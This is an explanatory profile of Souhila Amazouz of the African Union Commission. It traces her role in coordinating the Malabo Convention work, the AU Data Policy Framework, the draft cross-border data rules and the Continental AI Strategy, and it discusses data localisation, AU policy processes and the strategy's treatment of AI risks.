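# Souhila Amazouz, digital policy officer at the African Union Commission

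## Who is Souhila Amazouz, and how did she come to work on digital policy?

Souhila Amazouz is a digital policy official at the African Union Commission (AUC), the secretariat of the 55-member African Union (AU). She worked as a broadcasting engineer in Algeria before joining the AUC. She is known mainly for coordinating work on the AU Data Policy Framework of 2022, which guides governments on using and sharing data, and the Continental AI Strategy of 2024. Her earlier public work was on cybersecurity, and in 2016 she presented the AU's cybersecurity treaty, the Malabo Convention, to a regional workshop in Khartoum.

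### The Commission and how it makes policy

*The AU Commission* lists many functions for the African Union's secretariat in Addis Ababa. Two of them, putting proposals before the AU's decision-making organs and carrying out what those organs decide, account for most of what an official like Amazouz does. For digital policy, the organs that matter are the Assembly of heads of state and government and the Executive Council of ministers. The people who write the policy texts have no vote on them. The Commission must also keep its programmes in line with those of the regional economic communities, which are groupings of states such as ECOWAS in west Africa and SADC in southern Africa.

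Eight elected officials lead the Commission: a chairperson, a deputy and six commissioners, who serve four-year terms, renewable once. The commissioner for infrastructure and energy is responsible for digital policy, reports to the chairperson and oversees one director, according to the job profile in the African Union's *Commissioner, Infrastructure and Energy (I&E)*. Lerato Mataboge took the oath for that post on 13 March 2025, according to allAfrica's *Her Excellency Lerato Dorothy Mataboge Takes Oath As African Union Commissioner* (2025). The head of the Information Society Division, the Commission's digital policy unit, ranks below the director and above the division's officers.

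The fullest account of the division's work is a job advertisement, the African Union's *Head of Division Information Society* (2023). The post covered telecommunications, radio spectrum, broadcasting technology, the postal service, internet domain names, cybersecurity, personal data protection and the use of digital tools in schools, health care and farming. The head also had to prepare meetings of the specialised technical committee, where the ministers responsible for the sector review drafts. The advertisement listed six direct reports and no indirect ones. Even if that figure leaves out consultants, the office is very small for so many subjects, which partly explains why Amazouz's name appears on work about cybersecurity, data and AI.

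The Malabo Convention is the easiest text to follow from request to adoption, because *African Union Perspectives on Cybersecurity and Cybercrime* (Amazouz, 2016) sets out each stage. In 2009 the ministers in charge of communications asked the Commission to write a convention on "cyber legislation" with the UN Economic Commission for Africa. Heads of state endorsed the request at a summit in 2010, and the ministers confirmed it in Abuja that August. Officials produced a draft in 2010 and 2011, then took it to regional workshops for central Africa in Libreville in November 2011, west Africa in Abidjan in February 2012, and eastern, southern and northern Africa in Addis Ababa that June.

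A last group of experts met in August 2012. The communications ministers endorsed the final draft, and justice ministers then adopted it. The heads of state adopted the treaty in June 2014 at their summit in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. The process took about five years from request to adoption, nearly two of them after the experts had finished.

The texts on data and AI that Amazouz has coordinated since then are not treaties. The Executive Council can endorse or adopt them without parliaments having to ratify them, but governments are not required to follow them. Their early stages are much like those of a treaty. In December 2025, Amazouz opened a workshop where experts from member states reviewed draft rules on data, which were then to go to the AU's policy organs, according to the Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations*.

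### From broadcasting engineer to policy officer

Two short biographies describe her time in Algeria slightly differently. According to the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG), she spent more than ten years at the Algerian Broadcasting Corporation as a chief engineer specialising in spectrum management and network planning. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, describes her as a former senior development engineer there. She may have held both posts in turn, or the titles may be different translations of the same one. AfriSIG's biography is more detailed, but her employer, the AUC, is one of the three organisations behind the school.

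Her published biographies don't include her education or the year she joined the AUC. She had joined by July 2016, when the Khartoum workshop took place.

Spectrum management means sharing out radio frequencies. Two transmitters that use the same frequency within range of each other interfere, and a receiver between them may pick up neither signal properly. Governments therefore set aside bands of frequencies for uses such as television, mobile phones and air traffic, and license particular users within each band. Within these limits, a broadcaster's engineers choose a frequency, power and antenna for each mast to reach the intended audience without disrupting reception elsewhere. Network planning means making these choices for all the masts together. Since radio waves cross borders, neighbouring states also have to agree on who uses which frequency where, much of it through the ITU.

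That international work most likely led her to the AUC, though neither biography gives a reason for the move. Both list her as Senior Radio Communication Officer in the Commission's Information Society Division, a role close to her previous work. According to AfriSIG, she contributed there to policies and regulations on radio and information technology. She also worked with member states to harmonise their laws and advised them on cybersecurity, internet governance, broadband and spectrum. The same small division handled both radio frequencies and personal data, so she could move into digital policy without changing offices, as she seems to have done.

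Her later titles do not mention radio. She signed the Khartoum slides in July 2016 as Senior Policy Officer. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists her in its acknowledgements as Senior Digital Policy Officer. The African Union's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration* (2025), a report on a conference in Addis Ababa, gives her title in its contact details as Senior Digital Policy Expert. In December 2025 the Panafrican News Agency called her Officer in Charge of the Information Society Division.

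None of these sources describes a change of title as a promotion, so the sequence may not show a steady rise. Small differences in wording probably mean little, since AfriSIG's undated biography uses "Senior Policy Officer" in its heading and the radio title in its first sentence.

"Officer in Charge" is a larger difference. In international organisations, the phrase normally means someone who runs a unit while the post of head is vacant or its holder is away. The acknowledgements of the 2024 strategy name Waleed Hamdi as head of the division. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 AFRICAN UNION OPEN FORUM 2024* (2024) lists him under the same title as a speaker at the AU's session of that year's Internet Governance Forum, the annual UN meeting on internet policy. The news agency did not report whether Hamdi had left or how long the arrangement would last. It is therefore unclear who heads the division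 in 2026, since Hamdi is the last person on record with the title of head but Amazouz is the last on record as running the office.

### The Khartoum talk and the Malabo Convention

The ITU and the African Telecommunications Union held a workshop on national cybersecurity strategies in Khartoum from 24 to 26 July 2016. Amazouz spoke there for the African Union Commission (AUC), as the title of her eighteen slides shows, so the slides are better evidence of what the AUC wanted governments to hear than of her private opinions.

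She began with weaknesses, noting that the spread of broadband had increased the need to protect citizens, businesses and governments, but that governments were at very different stages in writing policy and law. Some countries lacked the know-how to monitor and defend their networks, which left them open to cyberterrorism and espionage. Many had proposed legislation, but the use of security systems remained low in both the public and the private sector. She also pointed to "considerable progress" on model laws and guidelines that regional bodies in west, central and southern Africa had written for their members. Regional texts can diverge, however, and the stated aim of the Malabo Convention was a common approach for the whole continent, with minimum standards and procedures.

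The treaty covers a good deal more than security. Amazouz went through its four parts:

- Part I deals with electronic commerce, including contracts in electronic form and the security of transactions.
- Part II deals with personal data: the institutions that protect it, the conditions for processing it, the rights of the people concerned and the duties of whoever controls the data.
- Part III deals with cybersecurity and cybercrime. States are to set up a national framework and monitoring structures, and to help one another and exchange information. They are also to adapt existing offences and penalties to digital technology and to create new offences, such as attacks on computer systems and on data.
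- Part IV contains the common and final provisions.

Eight states had signed the treaty by then: Benin, Chad, Congo, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone and Zambia. The treaty needed fifteen ratifications to take effect, and signatures did not count toward that total. A government signs to show that it intends to go further, but the treaty binds the state only once it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. Amazouz did not say how many states had ratified.

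The convention entered into force almost seven years later, on 8 June 2023, according to the African Union's *AU holds a workshop on Cyber Diplomacy* (2024). The treaty was to take effect thirty days after the Commission received the fifteenth ratification, so the fifteenth must have arrived in early May. By February 2024 only one more state had ratified, bringing the total to sixteen out of 55, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024). That state was São Tomé and Príncipe, which was already on Amazouz's list of signatories in 2016. The continent's largest economies, including Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Morocco, had not ratified, and neither had Ethiopia, which hosts the AUC.

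According to Chatham House, this limits the convention's credibility and leaves the AU without a shared base for cooperation. That seems right where one state needs another's help, for instance to pursue an attacker across a border, but less clearly so for domestic law, since a government can copy the treaty's provisions into its own statutes without ratifying it. A count of ratifications also measures only the first step of Amazouz's 2016 implementation plan, which was ratification by fifteen countries. The later steps were national and regional laws based on the treaty, training and public awareness campaigns, and emergency teams to identify and respond to attacks.

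Near the end of the slides she made the point more bluntly: "Cyber crime cannot be defeated by any law or convention alone." She argued that security also depended on collaboration among everyone who governs and operates the internet, a standard position in internet governance. That position also suited the African Union Commission, which could draft, advise and convene but could not make any state ratify a convention.

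Much of the rest of the talk was therefore about partners. The Commission was finalising an agreement with AfricaCERT on information security. It was also working with the US government and the security company Symantec on a report about cyber threats in Africa. In February 2016 it had helped run a course on cybersecurity diplomacy for African diplomats with the ICT4Peace foundation.

She also called for the broad guidelines of a continental cybersecurity strategy, and that work has been slow too. Chatham House reported that AU leaders told the Commission at their February 2024 summit to speed it up. The strategy, meant to cover 2026 to 2030, was still a draft in 2026, according to AfriSIG's faculty listing. The listing names Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola, chair of the AU's Cyber Security Expert Group, as one of the strategy's drafters.

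Meanwhile, security institutions had taken on a growing share of the AU's work on cyberspace. The Peace and Security Council led the work on a common African position on international law in cyberspace, which was agreed at the 2024 summit. That April, the AUC's department for political affairs, peace and security ran a workshop on cyber diplomacy with GIZ, the German development agency. The African Union listed Infrastructure and Energy, the department that includes Amazouz's division, only among the participants. By then, her best-documented work was on data.

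## What has she done on African data policy?

Amazouz coordinated the AU Data Policy Framework and has since explained it to governments and worked on the more detailed rules it called for. Three drafts of those rules were ready for review by December 2025, but it is unclear whether the AU adopted them in 2026.

### The AU Data Policy Framework

The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* covers topics from broadband and cloud storage to taxes on foreign platforms. Its main subject is data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and move data.

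The Executive Council asked the Commission for a continental data policy in February 2020. Communications ministers commented on a draft at a video meeting in October 2021 (African Union, *Report of the 4th Ordinary Session of the STC*, 2022). The Executive Council endorsed the text in February 2022, two years after requesting it. The Malabo Convention had taken about five years. The data policy may have been faster because governments have less to fight over when a text doesn't bind them.

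The acknowledgements list a two-person taskforce: Moses Bayingana, then acting head of the Information Society Division, and Amazouz as "Team Coordinator". They worked under Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner at the time. The African Union also credits 24 other contributors, including staff of its development agency (AUDA-NEPAD), the African Development Bank, the World Bank, several UN bodies and the mobile industry group GSMA. GIZ and Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, gave financial and technical support.

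The acknowledgements don't match names to chapters. Researchers probably wrote a good part of the text, since it is full of academic citations and one table is labelled as the authors' own interpretation of published research. A coordinator can shape such a text a great deal, but no sentence in it can safely be taken as Amazouz's own opinion.

The framework starts from the problem that African countries regulate data differently, and often only in part. By its estimate, 32 of the 55 states had some kind of rule on personal data. Blocs in east, west and southern Africa had each produced their own legal texts between 2008 and 2013. Within one country, laws on data protection, competition, cybersecurity, electronic transactions and intellectual property can all apply to the same data, and they can conflict. For example, a competition authority might want a dominant company to open its customer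 records to rivals, while privacy law forbids it.

A business that sells online in ten countries may face ten sets of rules. The framework's case for common rules is largely economic. Using a dataset doesn't use it up, so restricting access wastes value, and many uses of data are worthwhile only at a scale that small national markets can't reach alone. The framework also argues that African states have mostly been "standard takers" in global negotiations and would have more influence with a shared position.

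The framework has seven principles: cooperation; integration; fairness and inclusiveness; trust, safety and accountability; sovereignty; a comprehensive and forward-looking approach; and integrity and justice. Integration and sovereignty are the hardest to reconcile. Under integration, countries should remove legal barriers to data flows within Africa, except where security, human rights or data protection require them, but under sovereignty they should also be able to manage their own data. A finance ministry that wants to keep tax records at home and a start-up that wants a cheaper server abroad could therefore both cite the framework in support.

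The framework is not binding, so it leaves governments to resolve that conflict. It offers "principle-based guidance" for each state to adapt to its own conditions, a process AU documents call domestication. It also affirms states' right to write data rules that suit their own priorities. For personal data, it urges them to ratify the Malabo Convention.

### Data localisation and cross-border flows

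Data localisation is a requirement to store or process data inside a given country. The framework accepts it as a policy option but describes it critically as the "artificial erection of legislative barriers to data flows". It lists several drawbacks: data held only within the country is more exposed to cyberattack and foreign surveillance, some countries have far too little data centre capacity for all the data such a law would cover, and rules that require only a local copy still make companies pay for storage twice.

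The framework advises weighing the costs of data localisation against its benefits, checking each rule for harm to human rights and limiting it to particular kinds of data. Its examples are Nigeria, which has localised some financial data, and Australia, which has localised some health data.

The African Union compares three models for transferring data between countries. Under open transfers, as in the United States, companies follow voluntary industry standards, which is good for digital trade but guarantees no minimum level of protection. Under conditional transfers, the model of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data may go abroad once certain safeguards are in place, which adds compliance work. Under limited transfers, as in China and Russia, the government has to approve the transfer and may require the data to be stored in the country.

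The framework advises states to choose a model according to their economies and priorities, but its other advice best fits the conditional model. It recommends that each country have an independent, funded data protection authority with the power to suspend transfers to places that lack adequate protection.

Whether a particular dataset may leave then depends on its category. The framework separates personal from non-personal data, recommends levels of sensitivity or security classification, and notes that health and finance often have stricter rules of their own. Suppose a health ministry wants to send a year of clinic data to a university in a neighbouring country, and its law follows the conditional model. The answer changes with what is in the file:

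| Contents of the file | Category | May it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, phone numbers and diagnoses | Personal, highly sensitive | Only if the other country has adequate safeguards and can enforce them |
| The same records with codes for names, and the key kept at the ministry | Best treated as personal | On the same conditions, though a leak would do less harm |
| Weekly malaria cases by district | Non-personal, low sensitivity | Yes, and the ministry could publish it |
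| Alarm and access plans for vaccine stores | Non-personal, classified for security | Probably not |

The framework warns that removing names may not keep data anonymous, because better mathematics and faster computers can make people identifiable again. Even without these advances, a record may identify a patient who has the only case of a rare disease in a district. The framework does not set classification levels or specify which levels of data may cross a border, so two ministries could classify the same file differently and stall its transfer. It therefore calls on the Commission to develop a common scheme for categorising and sharing data, and a mechanism for cross-border flows.

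### The "Data Without Borders?" session

At the Internet Governance Forum on 17 December 2024, Amazouz reported on progress. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?* (2024) is machine-made and needs some care. It often has "EU" for "AU", and in one passage about data protection authorities it has "incapacitate" where Amazouz almost certainly said "capacitate", meaning to give an institution skills and resources.

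She described data as a strategic asset that countries should use, with safeguards to protect people and economies from misuse. She listed several obstacles. Most governments still concentrated on personal data, and only a few had a wider national data policy. A shortage of storage capacity could hold up data flows across the continent. Data protection authorities needed more powers and skills because their job now went beyond personal data.

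According to Amazouz's figures, about two-thirds of African countries had a data protection law, though some of these laws were outdated. Fewer than half had an authority to enforce one, and some of those authorities were not yet working. Vincent Olatunji, who heads Nigeria's data protection commission, first said that 37 countries had laws, then corrected himself to 47, and said that about 17 had yet to pass one. The figure of 37 is probably right, because it matches Amazouz's two-thirds, while 47 and 17 add up to more countries than Africa has.

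The Commission had so far responded by holding workshops and, with GIZ, giving individual governments technical help. She said Zambia was about to finish a national data policy and Smart Africa, an alliance of 41 African states, had supported Senegal and Ghana. Three countries in nearly three years is slow progress for a continent of 55 states, although participants at the session also heard that Uganda had a working draft.

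The other panellists commented most sharply on data localisation. Lillian Nalwoga, speaking about East Africa, argued that business costs will rise and data will move less if Rwanda and Uganda each insist on hosting their data at home. Paul Baker, a trade consultant, doubted that data is always safer in its own country. He thought small firms would pay more for worse services, and that storage earns little because most of the money is in tools for analysing data. He had needed to send his passport details to Germany to attend the conference. Olatunji called full localisation impossible and wanted the AU to lead in deciding which categories of data must stay at home.

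Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa was more sympathetic to keeping data local, but "within an African context" rather than within each country. She proposed a grid showing how far confidential, private and public data could each travel at the national, regional and continental levels. She also said that African data protection laws directly conflicted with the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the agreement meant to create a single African market. A business in Rwanda has 12 million potential customers at home, compared with 1.4 billion across the continent.

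Audience members raised the problem of national interests. Martin Koyabe, a cybersecurity specialist, complained that national data commissioners get mixed messages. He said they have a duty to protect their country's data, hear that trade requires opening it up, and then find that much of it is on servers abroad. Another speaker described research on Nigeria, Senegal and Mozambique that had found national interests clashing with the continental vision. She added that demand for cross-border data was low, partly because many governments still work with manual systems and unreliable records. The research was very likely *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, 2024), since it covers the same three countries and a later questioner called her Melody, Musoni's first name.

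The most direct challenge to Amazouz came from a participant who contrasted Europe's binding rules with the AU's voluntary ones and asked what the plan was beyond having countries adopt the framework, when parts of the continent lack a stable electricity supply. The participant also said the framework was mostly about localisation and sovereignty. That description is hard to reconcile with the framework's localisation chapter, much of which is about the costs.

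Amazouz replied that the two continents could not be compared, because some African countries were well advanced and others had barely started, and the Commission had to find common ground among all of them. She said governments could not wait until everything was in place to start regulating data, and that the Commission was setting up a committee of member states and regional organisations to agree on minimum requirements for data exchange. Olatunji wanted strong continental control, arguing that the GDPR works because it binds all 27 EU countries. A committee that seeks agreement is much weaker than such control, but it is about as far as the Commission can go without a new treaty.

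She also reported that regional economic communities had chosen three regional data centre projects, which AUDA-NEPAD was preparing to carry out. Digital Watch correctly credits her with these plans in its summary. Earlier in the session, Quaye had described a separate Smart Africa scheme to link existing data centres in four countries through shared cloud software, because many governments had built centres that stood largely empty.

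Amazouz argued that national data centres do not stop data from crossing borders if countries trust one another's rules. That is true, but Baker and Nalwoga were objecting to laws that force companies to keep data in such centres, and she took no position on those laws. Some African Union member states have such laws, so her caution is not surprising. When the moderator asked each speaker for one closing word, Amazouz offered "a balanced approach", then "forward-looking", and settled on "multi-stakeholder and multi-sectoral approach".

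### The three drafts of December 2025

A year later the Commission had texts to show. The workshop in Addis Ababa ran from 1 to 4 December 2025, with money from the German development ministry and the European Union. Amazouz opened it by telling the experts that data was "the bedrock of Africa's digital transformation and economic future", according to the Panafrican News Agency. They had three drafts in front of them:

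- The Data Categorisation and Sharing Framework sets common standards for protecting sensitive and critical data while allowing responsible use of the rest. If states apply it consistently, the health ministry and its neighbour in the example above would grade the same file the same way.
- The Cross-Border Data Flow Framework proposes "collaborative trust mechanisms" through which data can move securely between member states.
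- The Open Data Strategy advises governments on publishing public data for others to use.

The first two match, almost word for word, requests to the Commission in the 2022 framework. The order makes sense, since states would struggle to agree on which data may cross borders before agreeing on how to classify it. Still, nearly four years after the endorsement, the drafts had not yet gone to ministers.

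The news agency also attributed to Amazouz the claim that data, a young population and the rapid uptake of technology could add up to US$712 billion to Africa's economy by 2030. It gave no source, and the date looks wrong. We Are Tech Africa's *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity* gives US$721 billion as the projected size of the continent's digital economy in 2050. Both figures may come from *e-Conomy Africa 2020*, a report by Google and the International Finance Corporation, with two digits swapped in one case and the year changed in the other.

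The later date is also more plausible given the growth required. The moderator of the 2024 session put Africa's digital market at US$180 billion by 2025. If the figures measure roughly the same thing, the market would have to grow about 32% a year to reach 712 billion by 2030, but less than 6% a year to reach it by 2050. The news report does not show whether Amazouz or the agency made the error.

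Ministers could have taken up the drafts at the next session of their technical committee, held in Libreville, Gabon, in late October 2026. Romero Rams (2026) reported in *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* that the commissioner, Lerato Mataboge, called for cooperation on data governance and faster progress towards a single digital market. Shared regulatory standards were a main topic, according to Channel Africa's *AU ICT Ministers call for accelerated digital investment in Gabon*. Neither report mentions the three drafts. The week also produced a declaration on digital matters, according to L'Union's *Gabon Digital Week*, but issuing a declaration is not the same as adopting a framework. If the ministers did approve the drafts, the Executive Council would normally consider them next. That step took a little over three months in 2021 and 2022, so the same timetable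 would put it in early 2027.

Other bodies are developing their own data frameworks without waiting for the Commission's. Eleven central African states held a workshop in Brazzaville on 19 and 20 October 2026 to validate a framework for cross-border data, as allAfrica's *Afrique Centrale* (2026) reported. Three days later, allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) reported on a separate continental text on health data, which also has yet to go through the AU's policy process. If these texts define sensitive data differently from the Commission's drafts, they will add to the fragmentation that Amazouz's team set out to reduce.

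## What was her part in the Continental AI Strategy, and what has she said about AI?

Amazouz had much the same job on AI as on data. According to the acknowledgement in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), she "oversaw the coordination of AU technical team". Her published remarks on AI are few and mostly concern the data that AI systems need.

### Coordinating the strategy

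The French version, the African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle*, credits her with supervising and coordinating the team's work. That sounds a little closer to directing the drafting, but the difference probably comes from translation. As with the data framework, neither version shows who wrote which passages.

The African Union credits three of her superiors with leadership: Abou-Zeid, Hamdi and Kamugisha Kazaura, the director of infrastructure and energy. It also names about 45 contributors, nearly twice as many as for the data framework. They came from other departments of the AUC, the development agency AUDA-NEPAD, the African human rights commission, the AU's police agency and its centre for research on terrorism. Five regional economic communities, the African Development Bank and Smart Africa also took part. The largest group, eleven people, belonged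 to the AU's working group on AI.

Someone in Amazouz's position has to get trade officials, police and human rights specialists to comment on the same draft and deal with comments that conflict. The strategy does not describe how the team settled disagreements.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had an unusually large part in the strategy, with five of its staff among the contributors. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which went out for validation in May, thanks UNESCO for technical and financial support, but the adopted version mentions only the technical support. The strategy relies on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and suggests its tools for assessing AI systems and its courses on media literacy.

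In 2019, ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, asked for a working group to study a common African position on AI, along with training and a think tank. The ministers' committee approved an outline of the strategy in November 2023. The Executive Council endorsed the outline in February 2024 and told the AUC to speed up its work. In April the AUC held online consultations on four topics: AI's benefits, its risks, African capabilities and international cooperation. The Executive Council adopted the finished strategy in Accra on 18–19 July, about ten weeks after the validation draft, and the African Union published it on 9 August.

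The AUC took about five months to get from the Executive Council's instruction to adoption, compared with two years for the data framework. Other governments' work on AI probably explains some of the haste. According to the strategy, 67 countries produced national AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in 2024.

### The five focus areas

The summary of the strategy sets out five focus areas, divided into fifteen areas for action. (A later chapter lists governance as a sixth focus area.) They are:

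- **Benefits:** using AI in public services and in business, with agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors.
- **Risks:** protecting people, societies and the environment from harm, through ethical principles, regulation and technical standards.
- **Capabilities:** building up electricity supply, broadband, data centres, datasets, research and skills. Internet use in Africa doubled from 20% in 2015 to 40% in 2023, which the drafters still considered too low to support AI development.
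- **Cooperation:** sharing data, computing power and experience within Africa, and gaining more influence in global talks on AI.
- **Investment:** raising public and private money, mainly from within Africa, so that the continent has AI capabilities of its own.

The AU is some way from paying for AI mainly with African money. UNESCO helped to fund the strategy, and on 17 February 2026 the AUC signed a memorandum with Google on AI and digital capacity, according to CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa’s AI & Digital Capacity* (2026). The memorandum is consistent with the strategy, which also encourages deals with foreign companies, but it shows that much of the help is coming from outside Africa.

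Governments have to carry out the strategy themselves. When the AUC wrote it, only six had a separate AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

### Risks, safety and security

The African Union's strategy notes that AI systems can be biased because developers train most of them on data from richer countries. A speech system trained mainly on American English, for instance, may be useless to a farmer who speaks Hausa. The strategy also warns of discrimination against women, migrants, children and people with disabilities. Its remedies include assessing a system's effects before and after release, and investing in AI that works in African languages.

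The Continental AI Strategy is more tentative about jobs. It says automation could increase unemployment and inequality, but acknowledges that the effects on African workers are poorly understood. It proposes labour market studies and training for people whose jobs are at risk.

The Continental AI Strategy gives more space to disinformation. Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, makes it easier to spread hate speech or fake a video of a candidate before an election. The strategy recommends teaching people to check what they see online and creating a legal framework to regulate digital platforms. It also treats unlawful surveillance as a threat to democracy, yet it lists policing and crime prevention, which can use the same cameras and software, among the promising public uses of AI. It proposes independent bodies to oversee the use of AI and give redress to people whose rights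 it violates. These would help, but the strategy does not say which kinds of surveillance should be prohibited.

Technical standards for safety and security are one of the strategy's fifteen areas for action. The strategy calls an AI system safe and secure when outsiders cannot break into it, its data doesn't leak, and its operators quickly find and contain any breach. This is close to ordinary cybersecurity, whereas AI safety researchers usually also ask whether a system does what its developers intend when nobody has attacked it.

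The discussion of threats goes beyond the definition to cover fraud, abuse of women and children, loss of trust in government, and AI in critical infrastructure and weapons. One danger is a feedback loop between rival states. If one state's software wrongly predicts an attack, that state may put its forces on alert. Its rival's software then detects a real threat and recommends an alert too, which makes the first prediction look correct.

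Much of the Continental AI Strategy's list of threats comes from a British government paper on generative AI. The African Union Commission is supposed to organise African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks, host a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security.

Two other proposals concern the most advanced AI systems. The first is that the AUC should lead Africa's part in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI", though the strategy doesn't explain what these risks are or how likely they are. The second is that a regional ethics board should review applications from research groups that want to develop new, large-scale AI systems with a significant impact on African societies. This would be the strictest measure in the strategy if it worked. But the AUC has no power to make a foreign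 company apply, and Africa has only about 1% of the world's computing capacity for AI, so developers will build nearly all such systems elsewhere.

Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, criticised the Continental AI Strategy for covering security in too little detail to act on. The strategy is voluntary, so its effect depends on each government's political will. It contains no detailed measures against terrorism and no practical guidance on using AI in national defence. Enwereazu noted that armed groups in Africa have begun to use AI for propaganda and video editing, so far in a limited, experimental way, while many states lack the money and expertise to respond. Enwereazu also found that the strategy's call for transparent AI lacked detail.

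The point about terrorism is fair, and the gap is a little surprising given that the AU's own police agency and terrorism centre contributed. But a continental strategy is perhaps the wrong place for operational advice, and this one leaves further work to the expert group and a proposed centre on AI safety. The complaint about transparency seems overstated. The strategy recommends public registers listing the AI systems in use in each country, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. A government could start on these registers without much more guidance.

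### What the AUC had done by 2026

In the strategy's first phase, 2025 to 2026, the AUC and governments were to create the main institutions, write national strategies and find money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028.

The best account of progress is the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), issued on 16 April by the AU body responsible for preventing and managing conflicts. It shows that the expert group existed, but most of the other work was unfinished:

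| Commitment in the strategy | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | In place, under the chairmanship of Samson Itodo, and working on a policy brief |
| African-led research on risks | A study of AI's impact on peace, security, democracy and development was incomplete |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | The Council told the AUC to "explore" a more general AI centre |
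| Regional fund for AI | The Council asked the AUC to speed up its creation |
| Yearly conference on AI safety and security | The Council did not mention one |

The Council also asked the AUC to finish a Common African Position on AI, roughly what the ministers had wanted in 2019. It did not mention the five-year implementation plan that the strategy required from the AUC. Still, AI had become a higher political priority. At their February 2026 summit, heads of state named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the AU's champion for AI and digital health, and chose a theme for 2027 that includes new technologies.

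Whitehead (2026) reports in *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* that in November 2026 the AU called on countries to include AI-driven threats and online abuse in their plans on women, peace and security. The Continental AI Strategy had already listed this kind of abuse as a risk.

The April meeting also partly addressed Enwereazu's criticism. The Peace and Security Council called for rules that keep meaningful human control over AI, in line with the laws of war, and wanted the AUC to use AI in the AU's early warning system for conflicts. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcomed a shift from the Council's first meeting on AI in June 2024, which had focused on the technology's promise. They still wanted more attention to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and to jobs, facial recognition, and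 data centres' use of energy and water.

Dersso and Habu also warned that different parts of the AU could end up with conflicting AI policies. For example, the Council's communiqué supports industrial policies that promote data localisation, whereas the data framework treats localisation mainly as a drawback. A government that wants to keep its data in the country can now cite the communiqué to argue against the framework.

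### The Addis Ababa dialogue

Amazouz's most visible role in AI policy after the strategy's adoption was at the May 2025 High-Level Policy Dialogue on the Development and Regulation of AI in Africa. The African Union Commission organised it in Addis Ababa with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. Participants came from more than 40 African countries, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025).

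The senior speakers emphasised how little of the AI industry is in Africa. The AUC's deputy chairperson, Selma Malika Haddadi, gave the 1% figure for computing capacity and called for shared computing centres running on renewable energy. The commissioner, Lerato Mataboge, said the continent had 3% of the world's AI talent and that four countries (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt) had received over 83% of AI start-up funding in the first quarter of 2025. She argued that AI should narrow the digital divide.

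Amazouz moderated a panel on AI development, approaches to governance, and the cooperation needed to narrow the gap. Her panellists came from Senegal, the technology company Meta and Addis Ababa University. The African Union did not report what she or they said. Moderating the panel shows that her employer trusted her with the subject, but a moderator mostly asks questions, and the panel's title is not evidence of her opinions.

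The closing communiqué declared AI a strategic priority for the continent and included commitments to joint work on infrastructure, datasets, computing power, skills and research. It was a statement of intent, and much of it was already in the Continental AI Strategy.

The organisers planned the next edition of the dialogue for the AU summit in February 2026. The summit took place, but it is unclear whether the dialogue did, or whether Amazouz spoke there. Two months later, the Peace and Security Council cited the May 2025 meeting but no later edition. This is only weak evidence that the dialogue was cancelled, because the Council also left out a joint G20–African Union summit on AI that certainly happened. Haddadi addressed ministers there on 30 September 2025 in her *Keynote Statement*.

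### Her own statements on AI

Amazouz's clearest remarks on AI come from the December 2024 Internet Governance Forum session on data. According to the Digital Watch transcript, she described data as a resource for developing AI and other new technologies. While explaining the AUC's plans for sharing and opening up data, she said "we need to make data available for artificial intelligence" and added that the two were linked.

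An AI system learns patterns from examples, so a developer who wants to predict crop disease in Zambia needs records of Zambian crops. If ministries keep those records on paper or refuse to share them, the developer has to use foreign data or give up. On this point at least, the AU's strategy is similar to what she has said.

She also told the session that discussions on the AI strategy had led to a recommendation to speed up the three regional data centre projects and consider more of them. She was reporting on a policy process, though she plainly supported the projects.

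Two people in the audience asked about the risks. One of them, Baratang Mia, from an organisation that teaches women to code, asked how to stop biased data from deepening inequality, since the people who are online already hold most of the resources. Amazouz replied that avoiding bias and making data available for African development was "collective work". She then talked about building national capacity and helping data flow between countries.

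That answer was partial at best. With only 40% of Africans online, more data of the same kind would leave out the same people. Better coverage would require collecting data on those left out, or at least checking how well a system works for them. Her reply also did not address the other questioner, who asked how he could trust AI software without knowing how its algorithms reached their results.

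At the December 2025 workshop on the draft data rules, Amazouz said that the rules should help Africans to "responsibly, safely, and ethically use data", according to the Panafrican News Agency. She wanted fair representation for Africans in the digital world and economic benefits for all of them. Many AI ethics documents have similar aims, but she was talking about data. The agency's report connects open data to AI development in a passage it does not attribute to her.

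None of these remarks deals with job losses, autonomous weapons or the dangers of highly capable AI, so the strategy's line on existential risk doesn't show whether she worries about it herself. She may have left these subjects out only because both meetings were about data. She could easily have discussed such risks at events that left no transcript, including the panel she moderated in Addis Ababa.
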